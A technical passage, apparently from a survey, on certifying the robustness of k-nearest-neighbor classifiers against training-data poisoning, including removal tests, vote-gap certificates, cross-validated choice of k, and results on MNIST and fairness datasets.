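| 7 | 6 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 to 3 | 1 | 1 |

The number in the last column is never larger than the number of removals, because the vote-gap certificate also covers removals. It also can't exceed k/2, because there are only k votes to replace. The number of removals has no such limit. If the nearest thousand points are all labeled A, the prediction at k = 5 can withstand hundreds of removals, but the vote gap guarantees it against only two arbitrary changes.

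When the attacker can only plant points, the number of removals is the better measure, because the vote gap can understate how robust the prediction is.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR10

The guarantee can't exceed k/2, so Jia and colleagues set k to 5,000 for both MNIST and CIFAR10, which allows a guarantee of up to 2,500 changes. They found that a smaller k gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned points grew.

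They also studied radius nearest neighbors, a variant in which every training point within a fixed distance r of the input votes. The same vote-gap formula applies.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues used two defenses from 2021 that also rely on majority votes. Bagging trains many classifiers on random samples of the data (for MNIST, 1,000 classifiers with 20 examples each). Deep partition aggregation splits the data into separate parts (2,500 for MNIST) and trains one classifier on each. They tuned the methods to have similar accuracy without an attack.

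Both nearest-neighbor methods had higher certified accuracy than bagging and deep partition aggregation. With 1,000 arbitrarily poisoned MNIST points, radius neighbors' certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than deep partition aggregation's. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to how many votes one poisoned example can corrupt. It corrupts at most one vote in a nearest-neighbor method, whereas a modified example affects every bagging classifier whose sample includes it and can affect two classifiers in deep partition aggregation.

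The other reason is a technique called joint certification, which works only for radius neighbors. It certifies a minimum number of correct predictions in a group of test inputs without identifying which ones will be correct. All the inputs in a group must have different predicted labels. A deleted training point has only one label, so deleting it can take a vote from the predicted label of only one input in the group.

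Suppose the attacker can poison three points. Two correctly classified inputs have different predicted labels, each with a vote gap of 5, and ties go against the predicted label. Neither prediction is safe on its own, because the formula gives e* = 2. Even after adding three votes for the runner-up, the attacker must delete two points with the predicted label to change either prediction. The predicted labels differ, so changing both would take four deletions, and the attacker can make only three. At least one prediction will stay correct, so the pair's certified accuracy is at least one half.

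This argument fails for k-nearest neighbors because an inserted point can displace an existing neighbor, so the predicted label can lose votes without any deletion. With radius neighbors, an inserted point adds a vote but doesn't remove any.

Joint certification raised the certified accuracy of radius neighbors on MNIST by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned points. It helps users judge a system's overall accuracy under attack, but they can't rely on it to decide whether to trust a particular prediction. It also requires the true labels of the test inputs.

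These results compare nearest neighbors with the certified defenses available in early 2022. Li and colleagues used the certificate as a baseline in 2023, and Rose and Oprea cited it in 2026 along with bagging and deep partition aggregation.

### Exact checks when training values are uncertain

Checking one extreme dataset in place of a huge collection also works when there is no attacker but some entries in the training data are missing or unreliable. If a person's age is missing, for example, each plausible age gives a different version of the dataset. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies when every version leads to the same prediction.

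In this setting, each training point has a list of possible feature values, one of which is correct, and the labels and k are fixed. With N points and M possible values for each, there are up to Mᴺ versions of the data.

When there are two labels, an algorithm can check all the versions by building one extreme version for each label. To test whether label A can ever win, it places every point labeled A as close to the input as that point's list allows, and every other point as far away as its list allows. If A doesn't win in this version, it can't win in any. The amount of computation grows in proportion to N × M.

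With three or more labels, this shortcut fails because whether A wins also depends on how the remaining votes divide among the other labels. Karlaš and colleagues instead sort all the possible values by their similarity to the input and use dynamic programming to count how many versions give each label. This still takes polynomial time if k and the number of labels are constant.

Their method can check removals in one case, when the user can name the suspicious points and at least k others are trustworthy. Each suspicious point gets two possible positions, its recorded one and one farther away than every trustworthy point. Moving a point to the farther position has the same effect on the vote as deleting it, so the check covers the removal of any group of suspicious points. But it can't limit the group to n points, so it doesn't replace the removal test when any point in T might be planted.

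Karlaš and colleagues use their checks to decide which records a person should clean first. If every version of the data gives the same prediction, further cleaning can't change it.

### Why the best insertion is hard to find

The removal test checks the prediction for a single input and takes little more time than an ordinary prediction. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* studies a different problem, in which the attacker has a list of target inputs and wants to change as many of their predictions as possible. Finding the best attack is then NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the attacker inserts a single point.

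With k = 1, each target is the center of a ball that extends to its nearest training point. A new point inside the ball becomes the target's nearest neighbor and determines its predicted label. Attacking one target is easy, but an attacker with many targets has to find where the most balls overlap.

The hardness proof reduces the maximum independent set problem to this one. That problem is to choose as many vertices of a graph as possible so that no two share an edge. The proof represents each vertex and each edge by a ball, arranged so that the place where the most balls overlap corresponds to the largest such set. It uses one dimension for each vertex, so the number of dimensions grows with the graph. The paper notes that when the number of dimensions d is fixed, an earlier algorithm for overlapping balls takes time on the order of the number of points to the power d + 1. This is manageable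 in two dimensions but impractical for images with hundreds of pixels.

The removal test avoids both difficulties. It deals with one input at a time, and it only deletes existing points, so it doesn't need to search for a location. It doesn't find a single removal set that changes the predictions for as many inputs as possible.

NP-hardness offers little protection in practice, because an attacker doesn't need the best possible attack. The paper's approximate method inserts points one at a time, choosing a good location for each. In tests with k = 1, ten inserted points changed the predictions for more than half of 50 target inputs, both on MNIST with 10,000 training images and on a dataset of sensor recordings of human movement.

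Reducing the number of dimensions made the attack less effective. Compressing the MNIST images to 32 features with principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarizing data with fewer numbers, lowered the attacker's success by 26% for one inserted point and 12% for twenty. The classifier's error rose by less than 1%. On the movement data, the same defense lowered the attacker's success by 8% to 11% but raised the error by about 28%.

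*Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues) considers an attacker who changes labels instead of adding points. There are two labels, k is fixed and odd, and the attacker may flip up to m labels to cause as many wrong predictions as possible across the whole dataset. The paper's algorithm randomly divides the points into small clusters, so that most points have all their k nearest neighbors in their own cluster. It then tries every combination of flips within each cluster and uses dynamic programming to divide the m flips among the clusters.

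On average, the algorithm's result falls short of the best attack by at most a chosen fraction ε of the points. The running time is linear in the number of points but doubly exponential in d + k/ε, where d is the number of dimensions, so the algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest for data with many features. Like the best-insertion problem, it concerns the total damage to many predictions, so it can't replace a check of a single prediction.

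### Removal sets as explanations

A set of training points whose removal changes a prediction can also help explain that prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, propose using such sets to contest automated decisions. If an essay-scoring program gives a student a low grade that would have been higher without a few training essays, the student can argue that those essays were mislabeled or irrelevant.

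In one of their examples, a classifier wrongly labels a positive film review as negative. Removing a single negative review from the training data would have reversed the prediction, even though the two reviews resemble each other only superficially. They also found that some high-confidence predictions depended on relatively few training points.

Their method is for logistic regression, where removing a training example changes the whole model. It estimates the effect of removals without retraining, so it can miss sets of examples whose removal would change the prediction, or return sets whose removal would not. With features from the language model BERT, it returned a set for 79% of film reviews, and retraining confirmed the change of label for 72%. For essays, the figures were 9% and 8%. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) also proposes a robustness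 measure for contesting the predictions of linear models.

The problem is much easier with nearest neighbors. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) applies k-nearest neighbors with k = 5 to features computed by a trained language model. It finds a removal set by deleting the nearest training point with the predicted label, checking the new vote, and repeating until the label changes. This took less than a second per input and worked for every test input in both datasets.

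| Dataset | Training examples | Median removal set | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (toxic and harmless statements) | 6,980 | 211 | 3.0% |
| E-SNLI (pairs of sentences and how they relate) | 549,361 | 77.5 | 0.014% |

For half of the E-SNLI inputs, removing 77 or fewer of the more than half a million training examples is enough to change the prediction.

For nearest neighbors with equal votes and a fixed rule for ties, Su and colleagues' procedure stops at the minimum flipping removal. This is because, until the label changes, the first i points it deletes all have the predicted label and come from N(k + i), as in the removal test. Su and colleagues caution that their approach, which they also apply to decision trees and clusters, doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set in general.

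There is usually more than one smallest set, which matters if someone presents one as the reason for a prediction. In the example with k = 5, any four of the six A's form a smallest set, so there are 15 of them. A person contesting the prediction could choose the four A's that look most doubtful, and someone defending it could point to the other two.

The features raise the same problem as scaling computed from suspect data. Su and colleagues adjusted the language model on all the training examples and didn't readjust it after removing one, so the removed example still influences the distances between the others.

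## Certifying when the attacker may change k

The removal test gives an exact answer for one value of k, but cross-validation may choose a different k for each possible clean dataset. Li and colleagues found two ways to avoid rerunning cross-validation on all these datasets. In 2022 they computed a shortlist of the values that cross-validation might select and checked the prediction at each one. In 2023 they dropped the shortlist and checked every candidate value.

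### The all-candidates test

The 2023 method is the simpler one. Li and colleagues call it QuickCertify, and for a budget of n it works as follows:

1. For each candidate value of k, find the label that the input's k nearest neighbors give it. If two values give different labels, stop and return unknown.
2. For each candidate value, run the removal test with budget n. If the label can change at any of them, stop and return unknown.
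3. Otherwise, return certified.

Suppose the eleven nearest neighbors are labeled A A B A A A A B B B B, and the candidate values of k are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. All five values predict A, and this prediction survives up to 1, 4, 3, 2 and 1 removals, respectively. The largest budget the test can certify is the smallest of these numbers, so it certifies the prediction for n = 1 but not for n = 2. If the only candidates were 3 and 5, the test would certify a budget of 3. Adding a candidate value can never increase the budget that the test certifies.

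The paper omits the full proof for lack of space, but it is short. Suppose the test passes with label y, and take any T′ in Δₙ(T). Cross-validation on T′ selects some k′ from the list. The removal test passed at k′, so after any removal of at most n points, the k′ nearest remaining points still vote for y, and the classifier trained on T′ returns y. This holds for every T′, including T itself, so the prediction is n-poisoning robust.

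The test is fast because it never runs cross-validation. It sorts the input's nearest neighbors once, up to the largest candidate k plus n, and updates the label counts as k grows. For MNIST, with candidates up to 6,000 and n = 180, it sorts 6,180 neighbors. Li and colleagues report that the test often takes less than a second even on large datasets.

### It works for any rule that picks from the list

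The proof uses only the fact that cross-validation returns a value of k from the list, so the certificate holds for any other rule that does the same. The user can switch from 10 folds to 5, reshuffle the data, break ties between values of k at random, or pick k from the list by hand.

This means the training pipeline no longer has to keep points in their folds, and the checker doesn't need to know how the deployed system breaks ties between values of k. The other requirements, on distances and on ties between neighbors or labels, still apply.

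The same argument applies when cross-validation tunes more than k. If it also chooses between two distance measures, the removal test can run on every pair of distance measure and k, because the test needs only the order of the neighbors.

### Robust predictions it misses

The all-candidates test is exact for a stricter property than robustness. It requires the label to stay the same for every combination of a removal set and a candidate k, but cross-validation produces only one k for each removal set. The test can therefore fail because of a combination that never occurs.

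The test can fail to certify a prediction because of a k that cross-validation would never select. Suppose there are two labels, and only 20 training points have the rarer one. At k = 41 or more, the common label always wins. If the list includes such a value, the test can't certify any prediction of the rare label, even if values that large are so inaccurate that no removal within the budget could make cross-validation select one.

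In other cases cross-validation can select the k at which the label changes, but only after a different removal from the one that changes the label. The twelve points on a line give an example if we move the input from 0 to −0.6. Its nearest neighbors are then the A at −2, the B at 1, and the A's at −3.1 and −4.3. Both k = 1 and k = 3 give label A. With n = 1, the label at k = 3 stays A after any removal. At k = 1, removing the point at −2 makes the B at 1 the nearest neighbor, so the test fails.

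But without the point at −2, k = 1 makes six errors out of eleven and k = 3 makes five, so cross-validation selects k = 3 and the label stays A. Cross-validation selects k = 1 only if the attacker removes 102, or −49.2 if ties favor the smaller k. Both removals leave the A at −2 in place, so the label is still A. The prediction is therefore 1-poisoning robust, but the all-candidates test can't certify it. Restricting the test to values of k that cross-validation can select wouldn't help, because it can select both. A certifier has to match each removal set with the k that cross-validation selects after that removal.

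### Extending the test to insertions and other changes

The same reasoning extends Jia and colleagues' vote-gap certificate to a system that tunes k. Their theorem assumes a fixed k, so the following test is derived from their formula and is not a result they published.

At a given k, let sₐ(k) be the number of votes for the predicted label a, and s_b(k) the number for another label b. The guarantee e* is at least n exactly when

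sₐ(k) − s_b(k) + I(a > b) > 2n,

where I(a > b) is the same tie term as before. Suppose a wins at every candidate k, and the inequality holds for every candidate k and every other label b. Then the label stays a on every dataset within a poisoning size of n, whichever k the tuning selects there.

The extended test therefore works for users who tune k and suspect that an attacker deleted or modified points, provided they chose the candidate values of k without using the poisoned data.

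However, no input can pass the test if the list includes k = 1, because the left side is then at most 2 and the right side is at least 2 for any positive budget. In general, the left side is at most k + 1, so every candidate value must be at least 2n for any input to pass. For n = 180, the list can't start below 360.

If the attacker can only insert points, a sharper condition is available. After the attack, at most n of the k voters are new, and the rest are the nearest original points. The worst case for a is n new points labeled b placed on top of the input, which push out the n farthest voters. Writing c(a, m) for the number of points labeled a among the m nearest, a survives if

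c(a, k − n) > c(b, k − n) + n

for every other label b, or if the two sides are equal and a wins the tie. Fewer insertions can't do more damage, because each additional one gives b a vote and removes at most one old voter for b.

For the eleven neighbors above, the two conditions give:

| k | Vote for A and B | Arbitrary changes A can withstand | Insertions A can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
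| 3 | 2 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 to 3 | 1 | 3 |

At k = 9 the two farthest voters are labeled B, so each of the first two insertions only replaces one B vote with another. The vote gap can't reflect this because it also covers an attacker who relabels the A's.

Neither condition can certify anything at k = 1, because one point inserted at the input always decides the vote. That point changes the prediction only if cross-validation selects k = 1 on the poisoned data, so some of the predictions they fail to certify may be robust. But a user who wants a guarantee against insertions has to leave small values of k off the list, even though they tend to be more accurate without an attack.

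### The shortlist of k

Li and colleagues took the other approach in their 2022 paper on nearest neighbors. Their slides describe two steps. The first replaces each candidate k's single cross-validation error with a range and finds a set that contains every k the tuning might select. The second checks whether the predicted label stays the same for every k in that set.

Their 2023 fairness paper writes out the procedure for flipped labels. The outline is the same for removals:

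1. For each candidate k and each held-out point, determine whether the point *may* be misclassified (at least one possible clean dataset leads to an error) and whether it *must* be (every one does).
2. Count the points of each kind in every fold, turn the counts into shares, and average the shares over the folds. The must-err points give a lower bound on the error of k, and the may-err points give an upper bound.
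3. Find the smallest upper bound among all the candidate values.
4. Keep every k whose lower bound is no larger than that.

Li and colleagues give an example with four candidates whose errors lie in the ranges 0.1 to 0.2, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.3 to 0.5. The smallest upper bound is 0.2, so the first two candidates stay on the shortlist. (The pseudocode takes the minimum over p upper bounds, where p is the number of folds. The text makes clear that it should cover all the candidate values.)

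To prove that the shortlist is sound, let U be the smallest upper bound and let k* be the candidate it belongs to. Take any possible clean dataset T′ and any k that isn't on the shortlist. On T′, the error of k is at least its lower bound, which is greater than U, and the error of k* is at most U. So k has a larger error than k*, and cross-validation won't select it. The inequality is strict, so the rule for breaking ties between values of k doesn't matter.

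The certifier then runs the removal test at each k on the shortlist. It certifies the prediction if every k gives the same label and the attacker cannot change that label at any of them. The shortlist is part of the candidate list, so this method certifies every prediction that passes the all-candidates test, and possibly more.

The extra certificates require a pass over the whole training set, because the certifier has to examine every held-out point at every candidate k. This takes about as many checks as one round of cross-validation. The shortlist is the same for all inputs with the same T and n, so it only has to be computed once for them. But it depends on how the points are divided into folds, so the certificates are no longer valid if the points are reshuffled into different folds.

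### Classifying the held-out points

For removals, the certifier can decide between *may* and *must* by counting neighbors among the k + n nearest to a held-out point in the other folds. Intuitively, as the slides explain, if the point has label y, the attacker turns a correct classification into an error by removing neighbors labeled y, and an error into a correct classification by removing neighbors with other labels.

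A held-out point with label y may be misclassified if it is misclassified already or if y fails the removal test. It must be misclassified if y can't win even after the removals that help y most. With two labels, we can check this by deleting n points with the other label from the k + n nearest neighbors and seeing whether y still loses.

With more labels, the deletions have to bring every rival's count below y's. Each rival b needs c(b, k + n) − c(y, k + n) + 1 deletions, or none if that number is negative. If the required deletions add up to more than n, y can't win outright. If the certifier doesn't know how the system breaks a tie, it should count the tie as a possible error for the upper bound and as a possible correct answer for the lower bound.

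These rules make it hard to exclude k = 1. At that value, a held-out point is certain to be misclassified only if none of its n + 1 nearest neighbors (181 for MNIST with n = 180) has its label. Few points in a well-separated dataset will meet this condition, so the lower bound on the error at k = 1 will be near zero and k = 1 will stay on the shortlist. The method is better at excluding large values of k whose errors don't depend on a few neighbors.

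### When removals shrink the folds

Removing a point reduces the denominator of its fold's error rate and may also remove one of the errors.

Suppose a fold has m points, of which u may be misclassified and l must be. If r of the m points are removed, the share of errors in the fold lies between

max(0, l − r) / (m − r) and min(u, m − r) / (m − r).

For the lower end, the certifier assumes that all the removed points were must-err points. For the upper end, it assumes that as few of them as possible were may-err points. It then has to find the divisions of the n removals among the folds that give the smallest and largest averages. It can do this with dynamic programming, adding one fold at a time.

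Without this adjustment, the shortlist can omit a k that the attacker can make cross-validation select. Suppose leave-one-out cross-validation on ten points gives at least three errors for k = 1 and at most two for k = 3. The unadjusted error bounds are 0.3 and 0.2, so the shortlist would omit k = 1. But if one of the three errors for k = 1 was on a planted point that k = 3 classifies correctly, removing that point can leave both values of k with two errors out of nine. A rule that prefers the smaller k would then select k = 1.

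In a large dataset the adjustment mostly affects the lower bound. Suppose there are ten folds of 6,000 points, and a candidate k must misclassify at least 300 points in each, which gives a lower bound of 5% on its average error rate. If 180 of these errors are removed from one fold, the bound for that fold falls to 120 out of 5,820, and the average falls to about 4.7%. This drop can matter when the candidate values of k have similar error rates.

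### The twelve points again

The example with twelve points and n = 1 is small enough to compute the bounds by hand. The next table shows what can happen to each held-out point if at most one of the other eleven points is removed.

| Held-out point | Label | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −51.1 | B | depends | always wrong |
| −50 | B | depends | always wrong |
| −49.2 | A | always wrong | depends |
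| −4.3 | A | always right | always right |
| −3.1 | A | always right | always right |
| −2 | A | always right | always right |
| 1 | B | always wrong | always wrong |
| 100 | A | depends | always right |
| 101.1 | A | depends | always right |
| 102 | B | always wrong | always wrong |
| 102.8 | A | depends | always right |
| 104 | A | depends | always right |
| **Must err** | | **3** | **4** |
| **May err** | | **9** | **5** |

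Removing a must-err point leaves eleven points and lowers the must-err count by one, which gives the lower bound on the error. Removing a point that is always classified correctly also leaves eleven points but keeps the may-err count the same, which gives the upper bound. The error therefore lies between 2/11 and 9/11 for k = 1, and between 3/11 and 5/11 for k = 3. Both lower bounds are below the smallest upper bound, 5/11, so both values of k stay on the shortlist.

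This is the correct shortlist, because removing 102 makes cross-validation select k = 1. Both methods return "unknown" for the input at 0, since k = 1 and k = 3 give it different labels. They can't return "falsified", because neither searches for a specific removal set.

Across all thirteen datasets, the actual error of k = 3 ranges from 3/11 to 5/11, so its bounds are exact. The actual error of k = 1 ranges from 3/11 to 6/11, so its bounds of 2/11 and 9/11 are loose.

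The bounds for k = 1 are loose because the method chooses the attacker's removal separately for each held-out point. The point at −51.1 is misclassified only if −50 is removed, the point at 100 only if 101.1 is removed, and the point at 104 only if 102.8 is removed. The upper bound includes all three errors, but an attacker with a budget of one can cause only one of them. The lower bound likewise treats −50, 101.1 and 102.8 as all classified correctly, although the first requires removing −49.2 and the other two require removing 102.

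The bounds treat each held-out point as if it had its own attacker, so the number of imaginary attackers grows with the dataset. For MNIST with n = 180, the bounds allow up to 180 removals for each of 60,000 held-out points, or 10.8 million removals in all, from a dataset of 60,000. The proof remains valid, but the ranges get wider, and the shortlist keeps values of k that the real attacker could not make cross-validation select.

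### The shortlist for flipped labels

When the attacker flips labels, the fairness paper's method only needs to check each held-out point's k nearest neighbors. To find out whether a point with label y may be misclassified, it changes up to n of the neighbors labeled y to the most common other label and checks whether y still wins the vote. The point must be misclassified if n flips could not make y win.

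With several labels, the result of the second check depends on which rivals lose votes to y. Suppose the ten nearest neighbors have four votes for one label, four for another and two for y, and n = 2. Moving both votes from the same rival to y leaves y tied with the other rival at four. Moving one vote from each leaves the rivals with three each and y with four, so y wins. Li and colleagues solve this as a linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints) and use two quick checks to skip it when y clearly can't win.

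To certify the final prediction, the method applies the vote-gap condition at each k on the shortlist, requiring the winning label to lead every other label by more than 2n votes.

The paper's procedure can't certify anything if the candidate list includes a value of k below 2n. With such a k, flipping the labels of n neighbors is enough to give any held-out point a majority for its own label. The lower bound on misclassified points is therefore zero, and that k always stays on the shortlist. But the final check requires a lead of more than 2n votes, which is impossible with fewer than 2n neighbors, so it fails for every input. The paper gives a range starting at 1 as an example candidate list. Its certified rates must have come from lists without such small values, or from code that differs from the published pseudocode.

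The pseudocode needs an adjustment similar to the one for shrinking folds. It flips the labels of a held-out point's neighbors but not the point's own label, which may also be wrong. Suppose n = 1 and k = 3 classifies every point correctly after any single flip among its neighbors. Suppose k = 9 does too, except for one point that it misclassifies with or without a flip. The pseudocode drops k = 9. But if that point's own label was the incorrect one, correcting it gives k = 9 no errors and k = 3 one error, so cross-validation selects k = 9. Allowing for up to n more errors in the upper bound and up to n fewer in the lower bound would make both bounds sound.

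### Results for flipped labels

Li and colleagues tested the method on six datasets common in fairness research. For the two smallest, they also enumerated every possible clean dataset to find which predictions were truly robust to flipped labels. The times are averages per input.

| Dataset | Records | n | Certified | Truly robust | Time to certify | Time to enumerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
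| Salary | 52 | 1 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Student (school performance) | 649 | 1 | 60.0% | 70.8% | 0.2 s | 23.0 s |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0% | – | 0.2 s | – |
| Compas (risk of reoffending) | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% | – | 0.3 s | – |
| Default (loan default) | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2% | – | 2.3 s | – |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% | – | 2.2 s | – |

The method certified two thirds of the robust predictions on Salary and about 85% on Student. Salary is small, so a few inputs can change its percentages a lot. On Student, the method was 115 times as fast as enumeration, even with a budget of one.

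The four larger datasets have no ground truth for robustness, so a low certified rate there could mean that the predictions are fragile or that the bounds are too loose to certify robust ones. Li and colleagues found no obvious relationship between dataset size and the gap between certified and truly robust predictions, but it's hard to tell from only two datasets.

The same method can also cover small changes to the input. If each feature xᵢ may change by up to εᵢ, the distance from the changed input to a training point t lies between

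√Σ max(|xᵢ − tᵢ| − εᵢ, 0)² and √Σ (|xᵢ − tᵢ| + εᵢ)².

The certifier finds the k-th smallest upper bound and discards every training point whose lower bound is larger, since at least k other points are always closer. It then checks the vote for the worst choice of k neighbors from the remaining points. The resulting certificate for an ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier covers both flipped labels and a range of inputs.

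The certified share fell from 76.2% to 43.6% on Adult and from 60.0% to 32.3% on Student when the researchers also required the prediction to stay the same if the person's recorded gender changed and numerical features varied by up to 1% of their range.

### Poisoned tuning in other learning methods

Poisoning can also change hyperparameters, the settings that a user tunes on data, in many other learning methods. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) studied the strength of regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from relying too heavily on particular features or examples. They attacked logistic regression and neural networks and let the defender choose the penalty again after each attack. The selected penalty increased with the number of poisoned points. A related earlier paper, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning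 Attacks* (2020), mapped the selected penalty against the position of a single injected point.

In these experiments, the stronger penalty helped the defender by making the model less sensitive to the poisoned points, so earlier studies that kept the penalty constant had overestimated the damage an attacker could do. With nearest neighbors, the planted point at 102 helps the attacker instead, because the change in k produces the wrong label.

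Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose the penalty on a small, trusted validation set that the attacker couldn't modify. They point out that cross-validation doesn't offer this protection, because the poisoned points end up in both the training and the validation splits.

Someone tuning k could use a trusted validation set in the same way. Planted points could still affect the choice of k by being neighbors of validation points, but they would no longer be test cases. The shortlist would also be simpler to compute, since removing training points wouldn't change the number of validation points or their labels.

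An attacker can also target the validation set alone. *Moshi Moshi?* (2025) presents what it describes as the first attack on the model selection phase. The attack generates validation examples to make the user select a model with properties the attacker wants, such as needing more computation. For a nearest-neighbor system, the all-candidates test would still be sound even if the attacker controlled the entire validation set, because the attacker could only change which k the user picks from the list. A shortlist computed from the poisoned validation set would offer no such guarantee. Li and colleagues note in their fairness paper that the certifier can still check the prediction if someone tampers with the tuning step, provided the set of possible k values includes every value the tampering might select.

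## Searching for a removal set that changes the prediction

The all-candidates test can fail on a robust prediction, so a failure leaves the question open. Li and colleagues then search for a removal set that changes the label. Their full 2023 procedure takes the observed training set T, the budget n and an input x, and works as follows:

1. Run the all-candidates test. If it passes, return certified.
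2. Run cross-validation on T and record which held-out points each candidate k misclassifies. Use the selected k to predict the label of x, and call this label y.
3. List the removal sets that might change the label.
4. Take a set off the list and remove its points from T. Use the record from step 2 to work out which k cross-validation now selects, and predict the label of x with that k.
5. If the new label isn't y, return falsified, with the removal set as evidence. Otherwise go back to step 4.
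6. If the list runs out, return certified. If the time limit comes first, return unknown.

The procedure can therefore certify a prediction at step 1 or step 6. It is faster than plain enumeration because step 3 skips most removal sets and step 4 doesn't repeat the whole cross-validation.

### Which removal sets the search can skip

For each candidate k, the program finds m, the fewest points whose removal makes the k nearest neighbors vote for a label other than y. If m is larger than the removal budget n, no allowed removal can change the vote at this k, and the program moves on to the next candidate. Otherwise it lists every removal set that contains at least m of the k + n points nearest to x. The rest of each set can come from anywhere in T, because distant points may still affect which k cross-validation selects.

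This rule never excludes a counterexample. Let R be any set of at most n points whose removal changes the label, and let k′ be the value that cross-validation selects without them. At least k′ of the k′ + n points nearest to x remain, so all k′ voters come from that group. Restoring the points of R outside the group doesn't change the vote at k′, because they are farther from x than the voters. Removing only the points of R inside the group is therefore enough to change the label at k′. Since m is the smallest number of points whose removal can do this, R must contain at least m points from the group, which puts it on the list for k′.

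The number of sets listed for one candidate k is the sum, for i from m to n, of

C(k + n, i) × [C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, n − i)],

where q = |T| − k − n is the number of points outside the group. Here i counts the points taken from the group, and the bracket counts the ways to spend the rest of the budget elsewhere.

With n = 3 and k = 5, the group contains 8 of the 135 training points in Iris, leaving 127 outside it. If m = 3, all three removals must come from the group, which gives C(8, 3) = 56 sets. If m = 2, each of the 28 pairs from the group can also be removed alone or with one outside point. That adds 28 × 128 = 3,584 sets, for a total of 3,640. If m = 1, each of the 8 points in the group can also be removed with up to two outside points, which adds 8 × 8,129 = 65,032 sets and brings the total to 68,672. The table compares these counts with those for k = 13, the largest candidate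 for Iris if the list stops at a tenth of the data.

| Minimum flipping removal | Sets for k = 5 | Share of all sets | Sets for k = 13 | Share of all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 0.01% | 560 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3,640 | 0.9% | 14,960 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 68,672 | 16.7% | 129,216 | 31.5% |
| 0 | 410,175 | 100% | 410,175 | 100% |

The savings are smaller for larger k because more points count as near. The full list combines the sets for all candidate values of k, and many sets appear more than once. If every candidate has the same minimum, the list for the largest k contains all the others, since its group contains theirs.

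Many sets on the list still can't change the label. In the earlier example, the eleven nearest points have labels A A B A A A A B B B B. For k = 5 and n = 4, the minimum is four removals, so the list contains all 126 ways to choose four of the nine nearest points. Only 15 of these sets consist of four A's, and A still wins at k = 5 after removing any of the other 111.

The published pseudocode runs cross-validation on every listed set before it counts the votes. It would take less computation to count the votes first, at every candidate k, and run cross-validation only if at least one candidate gives a label other than y. If they all give y, the prediction is y whichever k cross-validation selects.

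### When a candidate value already gives another label

The minimum is zero when some candidate k gives x a label other than y before the program removes any points. Every removal set then meets the minimum number of nearby points, so the pruning excludes none of them from the list.

The twelve points on a line are such a case. Cross-validation selects k = 3 and the label is A, but the point nearest to the input is a B, so the minimum number of removals at k = 1 is zero. At k = 3 the minimum is three, which exceeds the budget of one, so k = 3 adds nothing to the list. The search has to check all twelve single-point removals, just as the enumeration does.

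Li and colleagues call this case rare and write that "it never occurred" in their experiments. That is hard to reconcile with the drawing they use to explain indirect influence. There, a planted point outside the three nearest neighbors changes the selected k from 3 to 5 and the label from star to triangle. On the observed data, the three nearest points still vote for star rather than the predicted triangle, so the minimum at k = 3 is zero. Their drawing of a failed all-candidates test also has a zero minimum, since k = 1 gives star and k = 3 gives triangle.

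The pruning also never helps against an attack that works by indirect influence alone. Let k′ be the value that cross-validation selects on the clean data. If none of the planted points are among the k′ nearest neighbors in T, the same k′ points vote with or without the attack. They vote for the clean label, which isn't y, so the minimum at k′ is zero. Purely indirect influence is the reason for searching beyond the input's neighborhood.

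If the minimum was never zero in the experiments, no prediction in them was vulnerable to purely indirect influence, and every counterexample the search found removed at least one of the input's voters.

A zero minimum is probably not so rare. Cross-validation can score one k above another only if the two values classify at least one held-out point differently. Held-out points usually come from the same source as the test inputs, so we should expect the two values to label some test inputs differently too.

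Experiments show that changing k can change nearest-neighbor predictions. In *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) measured accuracy at different values of k on notMNIST, a set of images of letters. Accuracy peaked at about 88% at k = 10, so the predicted labels of some images must change with k. On MNIST without added label noise, a small k worked best. They explain that a large k can reach into neighboring regions with different labels.

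The candidate lists that Li and colleagues report make this more likely. Their Letter dataset has 18,999 training points for 26 letters, or about 731 per letter. When k is 1,899, a tenth of the data, a letter with 731 examples can supply at most 731 of the voters, so at least 1,168 must have some other label. At least one of the 1,000 test inputs probably gets a different label from this vote than from its single nearest neighbor.

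The remark could still be correct if it refers only to some of the inputs, or if the program used a shorter list of candidates than the paper describes. Users can check how common the case is in their own data by predicting each input's label at every candidate k, which takes one sort of the neighbors per input and no cross-validation.

The shortlist of k can help when the minimum is zero. A counterexample needs cross-validation to select the k at which the label changes, so the search can ignore any k that isn't on the shortlist. If a large k gives another label but is too inaccurate for cross-validation to select, dropping it may restore the pruning. The 2023 pseudocode goes through every candidate k instead. Using the shortlist wouldn't help with the twelve points, because both candidates are on it.

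### Reusing the first round of cross-validation

Each set on the list needs a new choice of k. Li and colleagues run cross-validation once on T and then update the result for each set instead of rerunning it.

The first round could also be faster. Lodwich, Shafait and Breuel (2016), in *Efficient Estimation of k for the Nearest Neighbors Class of Methods*, point out that standard software recomputes the same distances for every candidate k. They compute each distance once, sort every point's neighbors, and count the votes as k grows. On one dataset, this method tested all values of k in about 15 seconds, compared with almost five and a half hours for the usual approach.

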